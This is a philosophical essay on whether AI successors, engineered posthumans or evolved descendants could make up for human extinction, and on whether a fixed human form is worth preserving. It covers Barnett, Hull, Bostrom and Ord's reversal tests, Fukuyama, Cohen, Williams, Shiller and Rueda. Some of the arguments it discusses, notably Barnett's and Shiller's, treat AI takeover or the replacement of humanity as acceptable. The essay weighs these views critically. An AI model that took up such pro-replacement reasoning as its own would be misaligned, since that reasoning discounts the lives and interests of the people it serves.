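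### Whether successors would make up for it

People who care about making lives good, but not about making more good lives, will reject that last assumption. On this view, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the longtermist case, a lack of future lives "would not be such a loss". An AI takeover that killed everyone would still be a disaster for its victims, and the prospect of evolution would not make it less of a disaster, since nobody alive today would have lived to see humanity evolve into something else. The difficulty is that this view also implies that if everyone freely stopped having children, the end of humanity would hardly matter apart from the loneliness and hardship of the last generation.

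Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when humanity disappears. He holds that people's reasons to care are local and personal, such as the wish for successors who will remember them and value their work. These reasons apply strongly to the next few generations, but it is less clear how they could apply to people a million years from now.

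People who count all welfare equally, whoever has it, care about the 10^14 lives but have no special reason to want them to be human. Greaves and MacAskill use the word "human" for any descendants of comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. They estimate that with digital minds the Earth could support 10^18 lives over the same period, 10,000 times as many. If those lives were as good as human ones, replacement would be an enormous gain.

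Matthew Barnett, a critic of the usual case for delaying AI, argues that the vast size of the future is a strong reason to stop an asteroid that would wipe out complex life but not, by itself, a reason to delay AI. The asteroid would end civilisation and prevent any other from arising. If AI systems took over, civilisation would continue under their control, and they might create a great deal of value across the universe. He compares AI succession with the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next, in which everyone also dies and others take over. Barnett agrees that it would be terrible for the people alive at the time if AI killed them.

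But he adds that delay would also lead to deaths. Suppose a ten-year pause cut the risk of extinction by AI from 2 to 1 per cent. He estimates that AI-driven medicine could have saved about 680 million of the people who would die during the pause. This assumes that, without the pause, AI would have prevented every death from the first year, which is very optimistic. If 10^14 human lives are at stake, cutting the risk by one percentage point saves an expected trillion, nearly 1,500 times as many. If AI successors would fully replace those lives, the pause no longer has this benefit.

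Barnett's critics reply that he has no good evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. Children share their parents' genes and culture, so the next generation will probably care about similar things, while AI systems might not. Barnett answers that developers will shape AI systems with human data, and that the uncertainty is symmetrical because these systems could turn out better or worse than people. But the fact that they could turn out either way doesn't make the uncertainty symmetrical, just as not knowing whether a stranger is richer or poorer than you is no reason to expect your incomes to be equal. There is also far more evidence about human lives than about the lives of AI systems, if they have any.

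A deeper objection is that people matter for more than the welfare they experience. Few parents would accept the death of their child in exchange for a happier child, even if total welfare rose. Someone could likewise hold that human lives, or the line of descent that connects them, have a value that equally happy strangers would not replace. On that view, nearly all of the 10^14 lives would count as a loss.

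Barnett regards a special concern for the species as arbitrary. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments and seeing whether they still sound fair. He also asks people to choose between two futures. In one, everybody enjoys a hundred years of utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everybody suffers for two years and dies in pain, and new humans take their place. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but the first future is also much happier, so their choice would show only that the survival of the species is not all that matters. A fairer test would follow the same happy century with aliens in one case and human grandchildren in the other.

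### What a million years does to the argument

However much evolution changes people's distant descendants, they still continue the human lineage. The argument that evolution would have brought the loss anyway therefore fails for someone who values the lineage. It has more force for someone who values the present human form, which evolution might eliminate.

McMahan thinks death is a lesser misfortune for a newborn baby than for an adult, because a baby has almost no psychological connection to the future it loses. By analogy, people today might have less at stake in descendants who hardly resemble them. Suppose the human form disappears at a steady rate over a million years, and each birth counts in proportion to how much of the form remains. The 10^14 births in that time then count as 5 × 10^13, so evolution halves the loss from AI. If the form disappeared over only 10,000 years, much faster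 than the evidence from ancient DNA suggests, the loss would still equal 500 billion births, about sixty times the number of people now alive.

If only welfare counts, evolution is irrelevant, because successors with equally good lives would leave no long-run loss even if people would otherwise have stayed as they are.

Anyone who values the present human form has a reason to care whether it lasts another century or another million years, even if evolution would eventually change it. The only exception is a person who cares only whether it lasts forever, and that person will be disappointed with or without AI.

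## Whether there is a fixed human form to value

Someone who wants to preserve the present human form has to be able to say what it is. Some transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go beyond their present limits, deny that there is a definite form to preserve. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes Max More, a leading transhumanist, who wrote in 2013 that human nature is "just one point along an evolutionary pathway" and that no one owes it allegiance. His remark mixes a claim about biology with a claim about value.

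### Species without essences

In "On Human Nature" (1986), the philosopher of biology David Hull argued that species have no essences, though many people assume they do. An *essence* is a set of properties that all members of a kind share, that nothing else has, and that makes them members. Gold has one, because every gold atom has 79 protons and no other atom does.

Hull regarded a species as a lineage of ancestors and descendants that changes over time. Its members always vary, and selection could not act on them if they didn't. A trait that nearly all humans have will usually turn up in other animals too, and a trait that only humans have will usually be missing in some people. Some people never learn to speak, for example, and they are still human, though Descartes thought that language set humans apart. Hull allowed that a trait might belong to every member of a species and to nothing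 else, but he thought this would be rare, a matter of luck, and temporary.

Hull thought a looser kind of essence, which would count an animal as human if it had enough of the traits on some long list, also fails. Taxonomists had already tried to sort organisms by overall similarity, and Hull pointed out that this method lets them divide the same organisms into species in indefinitely many ways.

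The alternative is that an animal is a wolf because of its ancestry. Devitt (2018), in *Historical biological essentialism*, describes this as the consensus among philosophers of biology, although he has argued elsewhere that an organism's inner properties matter too. On the consensus view, an animal that engineers built cell by cell to match a wolf would not be a wolf, because it would have no wolf ancestors. An AI system with a perfectly human character would not be human either, but a very strange descendant of ours a million years from now would still belong to the human lineage. This view classifies such beings without settling which of them anyone should want to exist.

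Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, accepts Hull's case against essences but defends a notion of human nature as the set of properties that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved. He compares it to the entry in a birdwatcher's field guide, which describes a typical robin without implying that a robin with one leg is not a robin. In this sense, human nature includes walking on two legs, the capacity to speak and fear of sudden noises. Nearly everyone believes that water is wet, but that belief is not part of human nature because people learn it for themselves.

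In Machery's account, human nature can change, and there is nothing wrong with a person who lacks part of it. He considers the objection that this should not be called human nature, since it neither defines humans nor sets a standard for what a normal human should be like. He replies that the notion is still useful to scientists because it picks out the traits that culture alone cannot explain.

Tim Lewens defends an even looser notion in "Human Nature: The Very Idea" (2012). He thinks biology supports only a notion that covers whatever dispositions the species as a whole reliably has. Human nature in this sense has changed many times, and it gives no guidance about whether to change it again.

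More is therefore right that human nature is not permanent, but this is no reason to stop valuing it. The old centre of a town has no essence and has never stopped changing, yet its inhabitants can have good reasons to protect it. Hull's argument counts against people who want to keep the human form because they think it is what makes us human, but not against people who simply think that the form, as Machery's field guide would describe it, is good.

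### What freezing the form would take

A world government that wanted to keep the human form exactly as it is would have to choose whose form to keep, and from what date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* notes that "human" can refer to *Homo sapiens*, to older species of the same genus, or only to behaviourally modern people, who may have appeared long after people with modern bodies. Human populations have also changed recently. Nearly one person in five in Europe and the Near East carries the variant for blood type B today, but it was almost absent there 6,000 years ago, and a freeze at that time would have kept it out.

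Keeping the human genome unchanged would require removing new mutations, though genetic drift could be ignored in a single population of billions. Each child has 70 new mutations, so 100 million births a year produce 7 billion. To remove them, clinics would have to compare every embryo's genome with its parents' genomes. If the sequencing machines misread one letter in 100 million, each comparison of 6 billion letters would produce 60 false alarms, nearly as many as there are real mutations. Clinics could concentrate on the 1 to 10 per cent of mutations that affect survival or reproduction, but geneticists would first have to identify those.

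Removing every new mutation would not stop selection, which can act on variants that people already carry. One way to stop it would be to ensure that every couple had exactly two surviving children. The selection differential, which is the average difference between parents and their whole generation, would then be zero. But stabilising selection, the main natural force that keeps the human form stable, also works through differences in survival and family size. A government that abolished those differences would remove that force too, and harmful mutations would build up unless clinics caught them all.

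The other way is to counteract evolution by editing genes. If women's average height falls by 2 millimetres per generation, as the Framingham researchers predicted, clinics could cancel the trend by editing one embryo in ten to add 2 centimetres to its adult height. They would have to do this again in each generation. Thousands of other traits might need similar treatment, and because most genes affect several traits, correcting one trait would often disturb another. Even then the government would have frozen only genes, and better food and medicine could still change bodies, as they did in Japan.

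Preserving the human form would therefore mean steering evolution to keep people as they are now, and this would have to continue for about 36,000 generations to cover a million years. People who oppose genetic engineering out of respect for human nature may find this awkward. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, he met with worldwide condemnation and later received a three-year prison sentence, as The American Scholar recounts. People would have to either make his technique part of every pregnancy to freeze the human form completely or let evolution change it.

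A partial freeze would be much easier. Governments might counter only a few trends that people strongly disliked. Stabilising selection already limits changes in body size without burdening anyone.

### Two tests for status quo bias

Even if people could keep a trait at its present level, they might want to only because they are used to it. Psychologists call a preference for whatever already exists *status quo bias*. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), nobody knows exactly what changing human traits would do, so people rely on their intuitions, which tend to favour the status quo. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes two ways to check for this bias.

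The simpler one applies to anything that can go up or down, such as height or lifespan. Following the definition quoted on the EA Forum, it goes like this:

1. Someone believes that changing a trait in one direction would have bad consequences overall.
2. They consider a change in the opposite direction.
3. If they think that would be bad too, it is up to them to explain why no change to the trait could improve matters.
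4. If they cannot, they have reason to suspect that they suffer from status quo bias.

LessWrong's entry on the *reversal test* applies the test to lifespan. People who think longer lives would be bad should either accept that shorter lives would be good or give a strong reason to think the present lifespan happens to be ideal. Bostrom and Ord argue that a trait can take many values, but only a few of them can be *local optima*, from which a small step either way makes things worse. It would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one of them.

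Now suppose that selection is lowering average memory by 0.02 standard deviations per generation, because people with better memories have slightly fewer children. Many people would think this decline was bad, and some of them would also oppose using gene editing to raise memory above its present level. Those who hold both views have to explain why today's average is best.

They might say that evolution has already set memory at the right level. This is a fair reply for traits under stabilising selection, although the level at which people leave the most descendants may not be the one that makes them happiest. It is a poor reply for memory, because if people with worse memories are leaving more descendants, today's average is not the best level even for reproduction.

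Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* is for people who still insist that change in either direction would be bad. In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everybody's intelligence, and the only remedy is a gene therapy that permanently raises it by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears from the water, and people will become more intelligent than they were at the start unless they undo the therapy. Few would want to undo it. But if the higher level is good at that point, it is hard to see why it would have been bad to raise intelligence without the chemical.

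Selection differs from the chemical because it alters the genes themselves, so nothing springs back when it stops. To apply the test, one has to suppose that the trend reverses, as it did for some variants in ancient DNA:

1. For 50 generations, selection lowers memory by 0.02 standard deviations a generation. Parents cancel the decline by editing embryos, and the average stays where it is.
2. Selection then changes direction and raises memory at the same rate for another 50 generations. The edits are still in place, so the average ends up one standard deviation above today's.
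3. People consider whether to edit embryos again, this time to bring memory back down.
4. If they think they should not, they have a strong initial reason to accept that raising memory by one standard deviation would have been good in the first place.

Someone who would cancel the decline, and later the rise, passes the test because they consistently prefer today's level. They still need to explain why they prefer it.

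Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often give a good reason to prefer today's level of a trait. Doors, beds and aircraft seats fit people of today's height, so a sudden 20-centimetre change in everyone's height would be a nuisance. But this reason applies only to fast change, because over 1,400 years people would replace their furniture many times anyway. Risk is also a good reason to be careful with gene editing, but it counts against edits that would prevent a decline as much as against edits that would produce a rise, so it does not favour today's level.

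The test also covers less than it seems to, because it concerns only people's judgements about consequences. A widow may refuse to exchange her wedding ring for a finer one because she values that particular ring. She need not claim that it is the best possible ring, so the coincidence that Bostrom and Ord find suspicious does not arise. A preference for the present human form is mere status quo bias if its holder defends it by its effects and cannot name any effects that would be worse if the form changed in either direction, but not if they value the form as the widow values her ring.

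Defenders of the baseline argument can have status quo bias too, because the bias can favour an existing trend as well as an existing level. Most people would be outraged by a government programme that lowered everybody's memory by one standard deviation over 1,400 years. Someone who would oppose the programme but is untroubled by the same decline through selection favours the course that events are already taking. The government would be to blame in a way that nature is not, but the loss would be the same.

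### Keeping the form itself

People who think that something about humanity is worth keeping through change disagree about what it is. The most conservative answer is the human form itself. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama defended a version of this view in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He defined human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species that arise from genes rather than from the environment, and he argued that human dignity depends on it. He thought that if we set aside everything accidental about a person, such as wealth, skin colour and talent, something essential remains that deserves respect. He called this Factor X and identified it with the way qualities such as reason and emotion combine in a whole human being, rather than with any one of them.

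His best argument is about equality. People can accept one another as equals, despite great differences in ability, because they believe they share a common nature. If rich parents could buy their children far greater intelligence and self-control, both the children and everyone else might stop believing this. Because human qualities are entangled, engineers might also destroy something valuable while trying to remove something bad.

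Leon Kass, a molecular biologist who became a leading conservative in bioethics, emphasises human limits. According to an essay in The American Scholar, he defends the value of striving, since a good life that technology provided without effort would be worth less. Kass also trusts the repugnance that many people feel at things such as cloning. The essay argues that such feelings need rational scrutiny, because most people once found mixed marriages and homosexuality repugnant too.

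The main objection to Fukuyama comes from Hull, who challenged his opponents to explain why people must be essentially the same to have human rights. We don't withdraw anyone's rights because they cannot speak or reason. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021), a paper on how to think about enhancement, adds the philosopher Allen Buchanan's argument that people can see both good and bad in human nature, so their standard of goodness must be at least partly independent of it. It then makes sense to protect the good parts, but not human nature as a whole.

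If what matters is that the human form continues to exist, unguided evolution threatens it as surely as engineers do, and anyone who cares about it over the very long run should support the freeze. Fukuyama and Kass can avoid this conclusion by treating respect for human nature as a limit on what people may do to one another. Parents and governments would then have no right to redesign children, but nobody would have a duty to stop evolution. This fits the worry about equality well. However, the form could then disappear without anybody having done anything wrong, and their view would give no reason to prevent it.

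### Keeping what people are attached to

In "Rescuing Conservatism", G. A. Cohen defended an attitude like the widow's to her ring. He argued that people have reason to keep existing valuable things, even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. In his view, someone who would exchange any valuable thing for a slightly better one cares about the value it contains but not about the thing itself. Cohen did not think that this reason always outweighs others, and he did not extend it to injustice.

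Nicholas Agar applies a similar thought to human enhancement. He accepts *moderate* enhancement, which takes people to levels within or close to what is possible for humans now, and rejects *radical* enhancement, which takes them far beyond. According to Blackford, Agar's examples of the upper end of the human range are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Agar holds that members of one species can properly value experiences that have no value for another, so humans have reason to protect human experiences even if posthumans would find them dull. He worries, for instance, that people who could live extremely long lives would fear death more and lose their attachment to the people and causes they love now.

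Bernard Williams defends loyalty to humans most directly in "The Human Prejudice". He imagines wise, benevolent and fair-minded aliens who conclude after careful study that the world would be better without us. Unlike the alien fleet in Scott Alexander's example, they have no selfish motive. Williams thinks that a human who weighed their arguments and sided with them would have missed something, and that the right question would be whose side one is on. In his view, the universe has no point of view from which loyalty to humanity could turn out to be a mistake.

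One objection to loyalty to the species is that racists could defend loyalty to their race in the same way. Williams replies that "he is a human being" works as a reason for helping someone in a way that "he is white" does not. Racists usually feel the need to add false claims about intelligence or character. People do reason differently in the two cases, but that does not prove that loyalty to the species is justified. They might find such loyalty natural only because they have never met a non-human who could object to it.

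Blackford objects that human attachments differ. He doubts that there are many values that all humans share, and thinks dissatisfaction with human limits may be a widespread human trait. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has asked why we shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human". If many people feel this way, Agar's appeal to what humans value could support some radical enhancements. Blackford still favours moving slowly. People have to choose by their current values, which already include some openness to change, but radical enhancement could alter the standards by which they would later judge it.

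Attachment gives people strong reasons to keep humanity as it is in the short run, but weak ones in the very long run. People alive today love their children, their languages and much about their own bodies. They could lose all of these to AI, but evolution is too slow to cause any such loss in their lifetimes. People in the distant future will have their own attachments, probably to a form we would find odd.

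### Keeping the line of descent

Anders Sandberg describes a more flexible answer in an article for The Conversation on what humans might become in a million years. Some people, he writes, care about "the human project", an unbroken chain of generations since the Stone Age that could continue far into the future. They would be content for humans to evolve into strange new forms, but would probably think that software people and AI go too far. Sandberg presents this as one outlook among several. He expects humanity to split into several species, including a group of holdouts who call themselves the real humans.

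One argument for this answer is that people take part in things they did not start and will not finish, such as sciences, cities and families. Someone who plants an oak or adds to a body of knowledge relies on others to take over. Those successors need not be exactly like that person, but many people care that they are heirs, raised by the previous generation and free to continue or change what they receive. This answer also fits the biological consensus that a species is a lineage, because people are then loyal to something that can survive any amount of change.

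That flexibility is also a problem, because an unbroken chain can end in beings who feel nothing or who have lost everything that made the project worth continuing, as in the example of joy slowly disappearing over a million years. The starting point is arbitrary too. The chain runs back past our palaeolithic ancestors to apes and fish, and chimpanzees are as much the heirs of those fish as we are. It is also unclear why an upload should fall outside the chain, since it would preserve a person's memories and character in more detail than any child does. Someone could answer that the chain consists of parents and children, but then the family relationship matters, not the wider project.

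Most people who value the lineage would probably be happy for descendants to have six fingers but not to become cruel or mindless. If so, they value descent together with some of the capacities that a fourth group of writers value on their own.

### Keeping capacities or welfare

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's future, writes that he loves humanity "not because we are *Homo sapiens*, but because of our capacity to flourish". On this view, the human body and its ancestry matter only as means to flourishing. If other beings could flourish more, there may be a case for letting them replace us.

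Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, sets out that case in detail. He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble human ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human vices. His reasoning then has four steps:

1. It is wrong to gain a little at a far greater cost to future generations, for example by continuing to heat the planet, even if our choice affects which people will exist.
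2. There is no good way to separate this duty from a duty to give future generations large benefits when the cost to us is comparatively low.
3. Artificial beings could have much better lives than humans, who age, fall ill, hurt one another and need a great deal of land and food.
4. So once it is possible to create such beings, humanity should let itself die out and leave its resources to them.

Under Shiller's proposal, each generation would be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Nobody would be killed, coerced or barred from having children. He leaves open whether replacement would be a strict obligation or only the decent thing to do.

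Shiller answers three objections. The first is that imperfection gives life depth. He replies that designers could include whatever imperfections are good for a life, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery by luck. The second is that it would be better to perfect existing humans. He thinks repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair would be harder than starting afresh, and that human bodies would still use more resources. The third is that humanity adds to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial beings could be far more varied, and that people could still keep a token number of humans in small communities.

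Unless its keepers managed its genes, a small human reserve would not preserve much for long, because genetic drift would change it much faster than it changes a population of 8 billion.

Step 2 is fairly persuasive if one accepts step 1. Its weak point is the condition that humans must lose comparatively little. Shiller counts the comfort of the last generations but treats attachment to the species as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. He looks for something about humans that designers could not reproduce, finds only "naturalness", and dismisses it as an arbitrary thing to prize. Cohen argues that a thing can be worth keeping even if a replacement would have all its good qualities. Someone who agrees with Cohen will count human extinction as a very great loss, and then Shiller's duty does not apply.

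In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Rueda (2022) considers a similar argument for replacing humans with genetically engineered descendants. He formulates a Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, under which people have a moral duty to direct enhancement towards posthuman lives that are substantially more valuable than ours. He starts from the philosopher Julian Savulescu's claim that parents should have the child who can be expected to have the best life, and applies it to humanity as a whole. If posthumans had twice the average welfare of humans, their total welfare would be higher as long as there were more than half as many of them. A strict utilitarian could therefore conclude that humanity has a duty to bring about its own extinction.

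Rueda rejects this principle for three reasons:

- **Replacement.** Large parts of humanity would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably live side by side, with new inequalities and perhaps violence. A defender can say that a mixed world is still better than one without posthumans. Rueda answers that this gives up the principle's aim, which is to replace human lives altogether.
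- **Justice between generations.** People and laboratory animals during the transition would bear the costs, and posthumans would get the benefits, if they ever came to exist. Money for enhancement would also be unavailable for problems such as poverty.
- **Alignment.** We do not know what posthumans would value. We can no more imagine posthuman capacities than a chimpanzee can imagine ours, so the improvements we choose might mean little to them. Posthumans might also become dissatisfied with their own lives and seek to replace themselves in turn.

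A utilitarian can take the burdens and uncertainty into account and still favour the programme. Suppose a human future is worth 100, a posthuman one 200, and the future after a failed attempt 60. The attempt then has a higher expected value than staying human if its chance of success is above about 29 per cent. But the people who bear the burdens would still not be the people who benefit, and Rueda's complaint about justice does not depend on the total value.

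His third objection is harder to answer. It also applies to unguided evolution, since nobody knows what evolved descendants would value, but in that case nobody is asking people to make sacrifices for a particular result. The problem is different with AI because designers could choose much of what their creations want. An artificial being designed to want only to sort buttons would be perfectly satisfied doing so. Anyone who wants to replace humans with beings who have better lives therefore needs a standard for a good life that does not depend on those beings' own satisfaction, and the best available examples of good lives are human ones.

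A few writers would set even welfare aside. In *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014), Ted Chu argues that human happiness is not an end in itself and that humanity's purpose is to create new cosmic beings who will carry evolution forward. Blackford replies that nobody is obliged to serve evolution, and that people have no reason to adopt a cosmic goal that serves none of the values they already hold.

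### What follows for different successors

The four answers lead to different judgements about successors, and the differences do not simply follow how far each successor departs from present-day humans.

| What is worth keeping | Evolved descendants, much changed | Engineered posthumans | AI successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form | A loss, or no concern if the duty is only not to redesign people | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
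| What people are attached to | Acceptable if change is slow | Unacceptable if radical, acceptable if moderate | Unacceptable as a replacement for living people and what they love |
| The line of descent | Acceptable, however strange | Acceptable if they are the children of humans | Unacceptable, even if they flourish |
| Capacities or welfare | Acceptable only if they can still flourish | Welcome if their lives are better and the transition is fair | Welcome on the same terms, if they are conscious |

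Only the first answer treats the present human form as worth keeping for its own sake over the long run. People who give any of the other three answers can agree with More that the present form is one point on a pathway, but two of those answers still imply rejecting AI successors. Someone who values the line of descent, for example, would accept descendants with fur and tails but object to machines that look and talk exactly like us. So we can't conclude that AI successors are acceptable just because the human form has no special claim, unless the form was the only ground for objecting to them.

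The fourth answer supplies that premise but makes acceptance conditional. Someone who cares only about flourishing has to check whether a particular AI system can flourish, and should reject any successor that can't, whether it evolved or came from a laboratory.

Many people hold more than one of these views. A grandmother may love her family as it is, hope that it continues for thousands of years, and want her remote descendants to be happy whatever they look like. These aims conflict only if one kind of being has to replace another. Sandberg imagines that in the year one million there are still humans who look more or less like us, though fewer than now, living alongside trillions of artificial minds. He compares these humans to the Amish, whose way of life the surrounding United States makes possible and protects. Such an arrangement would depend on the stronger party keeping its promises.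 Apart from today's immediate threats, he thinks biological humans are most likely to die out because of a lack of respect, tolerance and binding contracts between humans and posthuman species.
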